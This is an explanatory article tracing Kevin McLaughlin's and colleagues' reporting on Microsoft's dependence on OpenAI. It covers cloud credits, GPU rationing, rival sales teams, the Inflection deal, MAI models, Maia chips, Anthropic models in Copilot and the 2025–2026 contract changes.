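# Kevin McLaughlin's reporting on Microsoft and OpenAI, and Microsoft's efforts to depend on OpenAI less

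## How McLaughlin reported Microsoft's growing reliance on OpenAI, 2022 to 2023

Kevin McLaughlin covers cloud computing and business software for The Information, a subscription news site about the technology industry. In 2022 and 2023 he wrote a series of stories, most of them with his colleague Aaron Holmes, about Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, ran the servers on which OpenAI trained its models (the AI systems that products use to produce text, code or images), and had begun to build its own products on those models. For much of the time since, Microsoft has tried to depend on OpenAI less. In his early stories, McLaughlin reported how the dependence developed, largely as it happened.

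McLaughlin started at *The Bangkok Post*, worked as a technical writer for France Telecom's research division and as a reporter at the magazine *Business 2.0*, and spent 11 years covering business technology at CRN, a trade publication, before joining The Information in 2016. Roush (2023) outlined this career in *The Information reporter McLaughlin departs*, a notice of 2 September 2023 that he was leaving the site. He returned as a senior reporter on 28 October 2024. In a staff memo that Talking Biz News published, the co-executive editor Amir Efrati called him "instrumental in our early coverage of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, alongside Aaron". Efrati added that McLaughlin had kept texting tips to colleagues throughout his time away.

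The bylines support this memo's praise of McLaughlin, though editors tend to praise people they are rehiring. Of the six stories that matter most here, he wrote one alone and five with Holmes. He was also away when Microsoft unveiled its own AI chip and hired Mustafa Suleyman to run a new AI division, and other reporters covered those stories. McLaughlin is a business reporter, and his OpenAI stories cover who pays for the servers, who gets to use them, and who ends up with the customer.

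### What the two companies had agreed

A cloud provider rents computing power and software to other companies. Microsoft's cloud is Azure, and its larger rival is Amazon Web Services. In 2016 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, ran its research on Amazon's cloud under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. This comes from court filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, went through in 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI negotiated a replacement: Microsoft would donate $50 million of computing over three years. Microsoft's internal slides listed a "halo effect" for Azure among the benefits. (Musk's side picked the exhibits, so the record is partial, but the slides and emails are Microsoft's own.)

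The goodwill faded. In 2017 Microsoft turned down a much bigger request for servers from OpenAI. Early in 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips used to train and run most AI models, and Nvidia makes most of them.

By July 2019 Microsoft had changed its mind and invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. In the joint release, Microsoft (2019) added that OpenAI would move its services to Azure and that Microsoft would be the "preferred partner" for turning new technology into products. OpenAI was still reluctant to sell much itself. Its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in the announcement that building a product "would mean changing our focus", and that OpenAI would license some of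 its technology instead. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any particular piece of it.

According to GeekWire, Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI but did not disclose this until January 2023, when it announced a third round of $10 billion. Microsoft (2023) gave the terms of the third round but not the amount. Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and services for developers. Microsoft would build OpenAI's models into its own products and sell access to the models through the Azure OpenAI Service. The agreement also let each company "independently commercialize" the results, though OpenAI had been avoiding products four years earlier.

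### A famous customer that hardly paid

McLaughlin's first story, published in The Information at the start of July 2022, was about ordinary server capacity. He reported that more than two dozen Azure data centres around the world had limited capacity to offer customers, and that the limits would last until early 2023 in more than half a dozen of them, including an important one in central Washington state. His sources were two current Microsoft managers dealing with the problem and an engineer at a major customer. Microsoft had described its outages of March 2020 as a temporary effect of the rush to remote work, but the managers described a shortage that had lasted more than two years.

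Petri's *Microsoft Azure Reportedly Experiencing Capacity Shortages Amid Global Supply Chain Issues* supported the claim by citing a separate report in The Telegraph that two British Azure regions had stopped offering some services to new customers. In a later post on The Information's forum, McLaughlin attributed the shortage to high demand for cloud services and the worldwide lack of chips. Chatbots did not cause the shortage, which came before the AI boom and five months before ChatGPT's release.

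In early November 2022, McLaughlin and Holmes published *Free Rent: OpenAI Deal Shows One Way Microsoft Seeds Its Cloud* in The Information. OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft had looked like a big win for Azure over Google and Amazon. Three years later OpenAI had tens of millions of dollars in revenue, but according to internal data the reporters had seen, it had barely generated any for Azure, because the deal included a lot of Azure credits that let OpenAI rent servers "practically for free". Another version of the story, which survives as a repost titled *Why OpenAI Spent Barely a Dime on Microsoft’s Cloud* (2022), cites "an internal document" as the source. The finding may therefore rest on a single document, though a company's own figures are better evidence of who paid what than an employee's memory.

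A cloud credit is a prepaid allowance that the holder uses instead of money to rent servers. Part of Microsoft's investment took this form, but the share is not public; Fortune (2023) described it only as "an undisclosed chunk". Invented figures can still show how the arrangement works.

Suppose Microsoft pays its $1 billion entirely in cash, and OpenAI spends $400 million of it on Azure servers. Azure gets $400 million in new sales, and Microsoft as a whole is out $600 million plus the cost of buying and running the machines. If Microsoft instead pays $600 million in cash and $400 million in credits, OpenAI rents the same servers and Microsoft is out the same amount. But because OpenAI uses credits instead of cash, Azure has a famous customer and almost no sales from it.

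When the deal was new, Fortune expected something like the all-cash version, with OpenAI spending part of the investment on Microsoft's cloud. McLaughlin and Holmes found something closer to the version with credits. On this arithmetic, the missing Azure revenue is weaker evidence of a bad bargain than it first appears, because Microsoft would have been no richer if it had invested cash and received it back as sales.

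The cost of the credits to Microsoft depended on whether it had spare servers. A dollar of credit costs Microsoft less than a dollar when servers are idle, because the list price includes Azure's profit. If a data centre is full, however, Microsoft loses the revenue it could have earned by renting OpenAI's free servers to paying customers. McLaughlin had reported four months earlier that many Azure data centres were close to full. The July shortage was of servers in general, while OpenAI trained its models on specialised GPU systems, so the shortage probably only partly affected the servers OpenAI used.

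In return, Microsoft kept OpenAI away from Amazon and Google. The exclusive contract already required this, and the credits reinforced it because they could be used only on Azure. Microsoft also gained prestige. Jason Zander, a senior cloud executive, had written in 2017 that "the pop from someone like Sam and Elon" would help Azure, though he refused to "take a complete bath" for it. Most importantly, Microsoft got technology to sell. McLaughlin and Holmes noted that the deal might pay off as Microsoft sold OpenAI-powered software to Azure's other customers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had made a related prediction in a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in the filings. She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return on its investment.

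*Free Rent* described that bet as it stood in 2022, before much of the money had arrived. Holmes and Efrati later reported that Microsoft received nearly all of the billions of dollars a year that OpenAI spent on servers. According to leaked figures in The Decoder, OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on running its models, as opposed to training them, in the first nine months of 2025. Credits reportedly still covered much of the training by then, but OpenAI paid for most of the running in cash. The approach also spread to other companies. Staff at the FTC, a US competition regulator, found investment combined with "substantial non-monetary value exchange" in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with the AI developer Anthropic.

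### Why Microsoft needed the models

In January 2023 Holmes and McLaughlin reported, citing a person with direct knowledge of the effort, that Microsoft had discussed putting OpenAI's technology into Word, PowerPoint and Outlook so that customers could generate text from a simple prompt. A second source, quoted in Slashdot's extract, *Microsoft Looks To Add OpenAI's Chatbot Technology To Word, Email*, said that engineers had spent more than a year building tools to apply OpenAI's models to customers' private data. The source said they were still looking for ways to stop one customer's data from leaking to another. Because Office is one of Microsoft's main businesses, building OpenAI's models into it was a much deeper commitment than renting servers to OpenAI.

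Later that month, just before the new investment became public, McLaughlin and Holmes published *How Microsoft's Stumbles Led to Its OpenAI Alliance* in The Information. They examined why Microsoft needed a start-up's models when its own large research division had been announcing advances in AI for more than a decade. Three employees who had worked on commercialising Microsoft's AI research told them the effort had moved very slowly. In 2022, a group of the company's AI researchers had warned its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Google and Apple were ahead in using some kinds of AI in major products such as voice assistants. Nadella had himself complained repeatedly to colleagues that research was not turning into marketable services fast enough.

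Court filings lend some support to the account given by people who worked on the slow project, though they may well hold grudges. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after looking into the gaps between Google's ability to train models and Microsoft's. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. Nadella testified that Gates would have preferred Microsoft to "just do our own". So whether to build or buy was an open question inside the company from the start, and Nadella and Scott chose OpenAI because they thought its line of research was more promising.

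Holmes, writing without McLaughlin, later reported how Nadella reacted to the results of that choice. In December 2022 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was briefing Nadella on tests of GPT-4, a new OpenAI model that was not yet public. According to Lee's account in The Information, Nadella cut him off and said OpenAI had built it with 250 people. "Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?" he asked. Microsoft now planned to build its search engine and office software on a model that its own models could not match.

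### Too few GPUs

In mid-March 2023, days before Microsoft announced the Office tools it later sold as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Holmes and McLaughlin reported in The Information that the company was rationing access to AI servers among its own teams. Three current employees told them that some teams building other AI tools had to wait so that the new Office features and the Bing chatbot, which both ran on GPT-4, would have enough capacity. At least one Azure customer also described a long wait to use OpenAI's software. The rationing had begun in late 2022, according to a summary of the story in iPhone in Canada's *Microsoft to Unveil GPT-4 Tools for Office 365 This Week*.

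Later evidence supports the claim, which originally rested on three employees and a customer, fairly little evidence for a company of Microsoft's size. In January 2023 Altman texted Nadella that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity", and soon afterwards that it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up for ChatGPT. OpenAI ran on Azure, so its shortage was also Microsoft's. The shortage persisted. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted Scott as saying in October 2025 that it had been "almost impossible to build capacity fast enough" since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, although Microsoft had added more than two gigawatts of data centres in a year, roughly the output of the Hoover Dam.

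The rationing story changes how *Free Rent* reads. In November the credits had seemed a cheap way to pay for an investment. By March the machines behind them were in short supply, and OpenAI, Microsoft's own product teams and Azure's paying customers all wanted them.

### Selling against a partner

On 21 March 2023, about a week after the rationing story, Holmes and McLaughlin published *OpenAI and Microsoft Are Partners, Until They Vie for the Same Customers* in The Information. They reported that both companies sold access to OpenAI's models at the same price, a fraction of a cent per query, and that their salespeople sometimes pitched nearly identical products to the same customers. As a result, Microsoft's staff praised OpenAI's technology while trying to lure customers away from OpenAI.

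The reporters had an internal document in which Microsoft told its Azure salespeople to describe OpenAI's own licences as "great [for] experimentation" but short on security, privacy and the features that large companies want, according to the longer extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI and Microsoft Are Partners, Until They Vie for the Same Customers*. OpenAI also had advantages. eMarketer's *Trouble is brewing in Microsoft-OpenAI collaboration, increasing acquisition likelihood*, which drew on the full story, noted that OpenAI had been slow to give Azure some new software to sell, including its speech-recognition model Whisper. It had also signed up Snap and Instacart before Azure could offer ChatGPT to developers. Microsoft's pitch won over at least one start-up, Touchcast.

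Microsoft had reason to prefer that customers buy from it rather than from OpenAI. A customer who signed with OpenAI directly had no particular reason to move the rest of its computing to Azure, and a share of OpenAI's profits was worth little while OpenAI had none. The Information had previously reported that Microsoft would receive 75% of those profits until it recovered its investment, and then 49% up to a cap, so in theory a sale by either company should still have helped both. Holmes and McLaughlin acknowledged that they did not know whether the partnership fixed the prices, or how much Microsoft passed back to OpenAI from its own sales.

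The Wall Street Journal reported the same overlap between the sales teams later in 2023. It described Microsoft as having "influence without control", as quoted in Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*. eMarketer had expected Microsoft to resolve the problem by trying to buy OpenAI outright, but Microsoft ended up with a 27% stake. Muppidi and Holmes report in *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI’s Technology* that companies bought more access to OpenAI's models from OpenAI than from Microsoft during the three years when Microsoft was the only cloud provider selling them.

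Microsoft had some part in making OpenAI a rival. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified in the Musk case about notes she had kept in 2022, when the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that figure before making the next investment. Murati's account of Microsoft's position is second-hand, since it came through Altman. OpenAI responded by hiring more salespeople and building up its business with large companies. By the following spring, Azure's own salespeople were pursuing the same customers.

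By the time McLaughlin left, Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its best models, was short of the chips to run them, and was competing with OpenAI for customers. No single remedy would solve all three problems. If Microsoft trained good models of its own, it would still need GPUs to run them. Designing its own chips would ease the shortage but leave Office and Bing running on OpenAI's models. Neither would stop OpenAI from selling to Azure's customers, which it could do for as long as the contract allowed.

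## Microsoft's own models and chips, 2023 to 2025, and who reported them

McLaughlin was away from The Information for nearly all of the first 14 months of Microsoft's search for alternatives to OpenAI. Holmes wrote most of the site's stories about Microsoft's models in this period, alone or with other colleagues. Anissa Gardizy, Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu covered its chips. Bloomberg and Reuters also broke some of the most important news.

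### Small models taught by large ones

In late September 2023, weeks after McLaughlin left, Holmes reported that Peter Lee had assigned many of Microsoft's 1,500 researchers to develop conversational AI that would be smaller and far cheaper to run than OpenAI's, though it might perform worse. Holmes's sources were a current employee and one who had recently left. Product teams were already adding some of this software to the Bing chatbot.

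The research group did not expect to match GPT-4. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Microsoft is Trying To Lessen Its Addiction To OpenAI*, it had neither OpenAI's computing resources nor its large numbers of human reviewers, who rate a model's answers so that engineers can improve the model.

The main technique was distillation, in which engineers collect a large model's answers to many questions and train a small model to imitate them. The small model costs less to run because it does less arithmetic for each word. *Cost Containment for Generative AI*, a summary of Holmes's story, put Lee's allotment at about 2,000 GPUs, a fraction of what GPT-4 had needed. One distilled model, Orca, had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable settings that hold what a model has learned. It matched ChatGPT on a difficult set of reasoning tasks but trailed GPT-4 on other tests.

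Distillation saves money and frees scarce GPUs, but it does little to reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, because the small model needs a better one to learn from. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models this way because its contract gave it unusual access to their output. Orca also started from Meta's Llama 2, whose licence restricted Microsoft's ability to sell Orca on Azure as a competing product. Microsoft was building other small models from scratch, including Phi-1, which was a tenth of the size of most freely available models and beat them at the narrow skill of writing Python code.

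In January 2024, Holmes reported in *Microsoft Forms Team to Make Cheaper Generative AI* that Microsoft had moved several of its top AI developers from research into a new group called GenAI. Misha Bilenko led the group and reported to Kevin Scott, according to The Decoder. The work was now closer to the products, though the aim was still a cheaper model rather than a better one.

### The Inflection deal

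In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and Nadella offered jobs at Microsoft to him and everyone else at OpenAI. Altman accepted, then went back to OpenAI when the board reinstated him. Kylie Robison of Fortune later recalled observers saying at the time that if the whole staff had moved, Microsoft would in effect have acquired OpenAI without the usual antitrust review. Four months after the offer, Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller company.

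Inflection AI was two years old. Its founders were Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the laboratory DeepMind; the researcher Karén Simonyan; and Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. The company trained its own models and ran Pi, a chatbot designed to be emotionally supportive. In June 2023 it had raised $1.3 billion, some of it from Microsoft, at a valuation of $4 billion. Pi had about a million daily users, but Suleyman admitted to Bass (2024), in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder*, that the company had not found a business model that worked.

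On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. In his staff memo, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella (2024) wrote that "several members" of the Inflection team were coming too, though the group included most of Inflection's 70 employees. Nadella also moved Bilenko's GenAI team, which made small models, under Suleyman, so it now had the same boss as the people who had built Inflection's large models.

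The fullest public account of the arrangement comes from Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). It had five parts:

- Microsoft made job offers to Inflection's staff.
- Microsoft paid for a licence to Inflection's intellectual property. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still license its technology to others.
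- Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged a line of credit it already gave Inflection and loosened the limits on how Inflection could spend it.
- Microsoft lent some of the departed engineers back to Inflection for a transition period.

The CMA blacked out the sums, but reporters had found most of them within days. Jessica Lessin, Natasha Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in The Information that Microsoft would pay about $650 million, mostly for a licence that let it sell Inflection's models on Azure. Bloomberg, in a story carried by the South China Morning Post, split the total into $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the legal waiver. Neither report appears to count the extra credit, so the deal may have cost Microsoft more than $650 million.

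Inflection used the licence fee to repay investors. Mascarenhas and Holmes reported that Inflection had told investors they would get back more than they had invested. Hu and Varghese, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, reported for Reuters that the venture firms Greylock and Dragoneer and some other investors would get 1.5 times what they had put in.

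Not every investor can have received 1.5 times their investment. At that rate, $650 million would repay about $433 million of investment, and Inflection had raised over $1.5 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia had supplied some of that money, partly as cloud credit, which probably explains part of the difference. Inflection was also trying to return computing capacity to its cloud provider, CoreWeave, for a partial refund.

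Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright had not been an option because it would have brought no material benefits. It said it already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported these reasons "to an extent" and pointed to some additional motives, which the CMA blacked out. Microsoft may also have wanted to avoid the merger review that an ordinary purchase would have brought, at a time when regulators were already examining its investment in OpenAI.

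Nadella told Altman about the move on Monday 18 March, the day before the announcement, according to Bass, although Nadella and Suleyman had been discussing it for months. OpenAI publicly congratulated the new hires and pointed out that its partnership with Microsoft depended on Azure's supercomputers. In his memo, Nadella called OpenAI Microsoft's "most strategic and important partnership".

The British inquiry opened on 16 July 2024 and ended on 4 September. The CMA first had to decide whether hiring people could count as a merger. It concluded that a team and its know-how can amount to part of a business, and that Microsoft had acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. The combined companies also had to have at least a quarter of some British market. They passed that mark in chatbots, measured by web visits, because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's. It reasoned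 that the 2019 investment gave Microsoft material influence over OpenAI. Inflection added at most five percentage points. The CMA could therefore have blocked the deal, but it cleared it because Pi was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter.

In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC had subpoenaed documents from Microsoft and Inflection going back two years. US law required companies to report acquisitions worth $119.5 million or more, as Redmond Channel Partner (2024) explained, and the FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft had gained control of Inflection while avoiding that review. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in the ABA Journal's *Regulators set the stage for AI antitrust battles*, said the company was confident it had complied. In February 2026 the FTC was also questioning competitors about Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses as part of a broader inquiry into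 the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026).

### A large model of Microsoft's own

When he was hired, Suleyman told Bass that the world already had several excellent models and that "the real challenge we have is turning those models into actual products today." Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, reported that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited what he could do beyond products.

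In May 2024, Holmes reported in The Information that Suleyman was overseeing a model called MAI-1. It was the first model Microsoft had trained since its big investment in OpenAI that was large enough to compete with the best from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It would have roughly 500 billion parameters, compared with more than a trillion for GPT-4 and 70 billion for the smaller open models from Meta and Mistral. Two Microsoft employees told Holmes that MAI-1 was separate from the models Inflection had released, though it might use some of the start-up's training data.

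Scott replied on LinkedIn, in a post quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft is building a new AI model*. He said that Microsoft built supercomputers, OpenAI trained leading models on them, and both companies sold the results. "We rather like this arrangement," he wrote. He added that Microsoft's teams sometimes trained models for their own needs, and that some of these had names like Turing and MAI. He played the story down but confirmed that MAI existed.

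According to the Reuters summary in the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft building new AI model separate from OpenAI's GPT*, Microsoft had not yet decided what MAI-1 was for and might preview it at a conference later that month. Microsoft made no MAI model public in the next ten months.

In March 2025, Holmes's *Microsoft's AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI. That's Easier Said Than Done* explained the delay. The models had taken nearly a year to develop because of technical setbacks and changes of strategy, according to the summary in *Microsoft's AI unit aims for self-sufficiency, develops new models*. Important staff had also left after disagreeing with Suleyman's management and technical approach. OpenAI released several generations of models in the meantime.

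According to a Reuters report in GDN Online, the story also said that Suleyman's division had finished training a family of MAI models that performed nearly as well as the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on common benchmarks. The division was now training reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and might sell access to the MAI models later that year. The evidence for such a strong benchmark result is thin, because Reuters attributed the report to one person involved in the effort and nobody outside Microsoft could test the models.

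Holmes also described a video call from the previous autumn, in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Relationship With OpenAI Is Not Looking Good*. On the call, Suleyman wanted OpenAI's staff to explain how they had made o1, their first reasoning model, think about a question before answering it. He was annoyed that they had not supplied the documentation. Microsoft's contractual right to OpenAI's intellectual property was enough to let it put o1 into products. To build a similar model, Suleyman's researchers also needed to know how OpenAI had trained o1, which OpenAI could withhold much more easily.

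Outsiders could first try an MAI text model in late August 2025, when Microsoft released MAI-1-preview. Microsoft did not give a parameter count, but said it had used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, a figure repeated in *Microsoft Dumps OpenAI*, a later article on the partnership. That is more than seven times the number Lee had set aside for small models two years earlier. MAI-1-preview is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each word, so it takes less computation to run than an ordinary model of the same size.

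CNBC reported that Microsoft's model ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral ranked higher. Votes and benchmarks measure different things, and the model on LMArena may not have been one of those Holmes had described in March. Still, 13th place is hard to reconcile with being nearly level with the leaders, unless the leaders had widened their lead again by August. Microsoft had shown that it could train a large model, but not yet one that would make a customer give up OpenAI's. It planned to use the model for some text features in its consumer Copilot.

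### Other models inside Copilot

Microsoft could also rely less on OpenAI by using other models in its products. In December 2024, two months after McLaughlin returned to The Information, Reuters was first to report that Microsoft was working to add its own and other companies' models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its paid Office assistant. In the version carried by the Cyprus Mail, the sources cited cost, speed and a wish to diversify. Microsoft was training small models such as Phi-4 and adapting models whose weights (the learned parameters) anyone can download. One source said Nadella and other leaders were following the work closely.

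To use invented figures, if a request costs ten cents on a large model and one cent on a small one, sending 70% of requests to the small model cuts the average cost from 10 cents to 3.7. Microsoft charges for 365 Copilot per user, not per request, so it keeps the difference unless it cuts the price. One source said it might pass some of the savings on to customers. Customers were hesitating. The research firm Gartner had surveyed 152 technology organisations that year, and the vast majority had not taken 365 Copilot past a pilot.

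Other parts of Microsoft were already using models besides OpenAI's. GitHub, its service for programmers, had added models from Anthropic and Google in October, and the consumer Copilot ran on a mixture of OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. Microsoft told Reuters that OpenAI was still its partner for the most advanced models, which fits the pattern of using OpenAI's models for hard requests and other models for easy ones.

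In March 2025, under the headline *Microsoft Trains New In-House AI Models; Tests Out DeepSeek, Meta in Copilot*, Holmes reported that Microsoft was testing models from Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI as possible replacements for OpenAI's. Suleyman's team was also trying out MAI models in place of OpenAI's. Microsoft had good reason to run such tests even if it never switched, since having a credible substitute helps in negotiating prices. The first outside model besides OpenAI's to get a large role in 365 Copilot came from Anthropic, later in 2025.

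### The Maia chips

Microsoft's own chips reduce its dependence on Nvidia. They reduce its dependence on OpenAI only indirectly, by making it cheaper to train and run its MAI models.

The Information reported in April 2023 that Microsoft had been working on the chip, code-named Athena, since 2019. That autumn, Gardizy reported that Microsoft would show the chip the following month. Her author page at The Information lists the article as *Microsoft to Debut AI Chip Next Month That Could Cut Nvidia GPU Costs*. She noted that Amazon and Google already used their own AI chips and rented them to customers.

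Microsoft unveiled the chip, Maia 100, in November 2023. It had 105 billion transistors, and OpenAI had given feedback on the design. In his March 2024 memo, Nadella described Microsoft's chip work as being "in support of OpenAI's foundation model roadmap". At that point Maia was a way to run OpenAI's models more cheaply.

In June 2025 Ma and Liu reported in *Microsoft's AI Chip Effort Falls Behind* that Microsoft was taking much longer than expected to design its next chip. The longer the delay, the further behind Nvidia's latest products the chip was likely to be when it went into mass production. Nvidia employees said Microsoft had been their largest customer by revenue the year before. Reuters, summarising the story, put the delay at six months or more, which moved mass production from 2025 into 2026.

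Gardizy reported in autumn 2023 that OpenAI was discussing making its own chip, which could put it in an awkward position with Microsoft. OpenAI later developed one with the chip company Broadcom. In November 2025 Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft had access to this work, except for any consumer devices, and would build on it. Microsoft's effort to depend less on Nvidia therefore relied partly on OpenAI.

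In January 2026, Microsoft introduced Maia 200, a chip it designed for inference, or running trained models. The chip has over 140 billion transistors and 216 gigabytes of fast memory. It performs more than 10 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, a low-precision format that lowers the cost of inference. Microsoft claimed 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using. It compared the chip by name with Amazon's and Google's chips, but not with Nvidia's.

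Microsoft installed the first Maia 200s in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa. It planned to run several models on them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for Azure customers and 365 Copilot. Suleyman's researchers were to use the chips to generate training data and improve their own models. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft would keep buying from Nvidia and AMD. Suleyman's group trained its next base model, MAI-Base-1, on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

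## Anthropic in Copilot, new contracts and Microsoft's models in Office, September 2025 to December 2026

On 9 September 2025, about two weeks after Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, The Information reported that Microsoft would pay to use Anthropic's models in its Office apps. Aaron Holmes wrote the story, *Microsoft to Buy AI From Anthropic in Partial Shift From OpenAI*, without McLaughlin. Citing two people involved in the effort, Holmes called it Microsoft's biggest step yet to rely less on OpenAI. Microsoft had for years used mainly OpenAI's models for new AI features in Word, Excel, Outlook and PowerPoint, but would now use Anthropic's for some of them.

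Microsoft reportedly added Anthropic's models because Claude Sonnet 4 did better than OpenAI's models at automating spreadsheets and at visual design in Microsoft's internal tests, according to Edwards (2025) in *Microsoft ends OpenAI exclusivity in Office, adds rival Anthropic*. Microsoft would keep the price of 365 Copilot at $30 per user per month. It would buy access to Claude from Amazon Web Services, McKay noted in *Microsoft is Bringing Anthropic's Claude to Office 365 Copilot*.

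Microsoft's contract with OpenAI already let it run OpenAI's models on its own servers. It would have to pay Azure's largest rival for Claude, and it would not charge customers more. So Microsoft was probably not trying to save money. The decision to buy Claude suggests that people inside Microsoft thought OpenAI's models fell short at some Office work.

### What Microsoft launched

The first release, on 24 September, was narrower than Holmes's report had suggested. Microsoft (2025) let customers choose Claude Opus 4.1 for Researcher, a Copilot feature that writes long reports using the web and the user's emails, meetings and files. Customers could also choose Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4 in Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps). Neither option put Claude directly into Excel or PowerPoint, where Sonnet 4 had reportedly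 done better.

A customer's administrator also had to turn on the Anthropic models, and Claude in Researcher was open only to Copilot customers who joined Microsoft's Frontier Program. The models ran under Anthropic's terms of service and outside the systems Microsoft manages, which would matter to a company worried about where its emails and files went.

Microsoft soon came closer to what Holmes had described when it announced Office Agent, which makes complex PowerPoint presentations and Excel spreadsheets from written prompts in the Copilot chatbot. Holmes covered it in *Microsoft Hopes Anthropic Will Solve Its Copilot Problems*.

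Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly plans to start using Anthropic models* treated the original report as a sign of a deepening split between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft responded that OpenAI remained its partner for the most advanced models, and promised in its launch post that Copilot would keep using OpenAI's latest ones. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Begins Rolling Out More Model and Agent Options for M365 Copilot*, also described Claude as an addition to the OpenAI models central to the product.

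The opt-in launch supports Microsoft's account, since customers who did nothing kept OpenAI's models. OpenAI was still the main supplier. But in late 2024 Microsoft had seemed to reserve hard requests for OpenAI's models, and now it was offering Claude in Researcher, which does some of the hardest work in Copilot.

### The contracts of October 2025 and April 2026

Five weeks after the launch, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and needed Microsoft's support. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. That puts the value of all of OpenAI at about $500 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%. OpenAI (2025) published the same terms.

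Several of them depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If OpenAI claimed to have reached AGI, an independent panel would now have to verify the claim. Six months later, *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026) announced amendments that removed AGI from the payment terms and ended Microsoft's exclusivity.

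| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Run through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Run through 2032; no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access to its models for developers stays on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers; other products can run on any cloud | Any cloud for all products; Azure normally gets them first |
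| Servers for OpenAI | OpenAI commits to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal | Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Continues through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | No change announced | Ends |
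| Microsoft's own advanced AI | Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other companies | No change announced |

The freedom to pursue AGI mattered most to Suleyman, because the old contract had limited what his division could build. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the new contract would cap the computing power used to train those models. The cap was well above what developers were then using to train leading models, but it still gave Microsoft a reason to train its own models without OpenAI's technology.

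Microsoft also kept the right through 2032 to use OpenAI's model weights, architecture, and code for running and fine-tuning models. Its right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Suleyman had complained about missing documentation of such methods when he asked how OpenAI had trained o1.

OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment, however, made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI as a customer. By the end of 2025 Microsoft had $625 billion in contracted future revenue from business customers, up 110% in a year, according to figures collected by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. If that total included OpenAI's whole commitment, OpenAI accounted for 40% of it.

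Holmes and Efrati reported in *Why Microsoft Let OpenAI Play the Field* that OpenAI had budgeted $450 billion for servers through 2030. An OpenAI employee told them the company planned to spend more of this with Microsoft's rivals, mainly Oracle, than with Microsoft. That would leave Microsoft less than $225 billion, which is below OpenAI's Azure commitment. The commitment may run past 2030, since the companies announced no end date, or OpenAI may have enlarged its budget.

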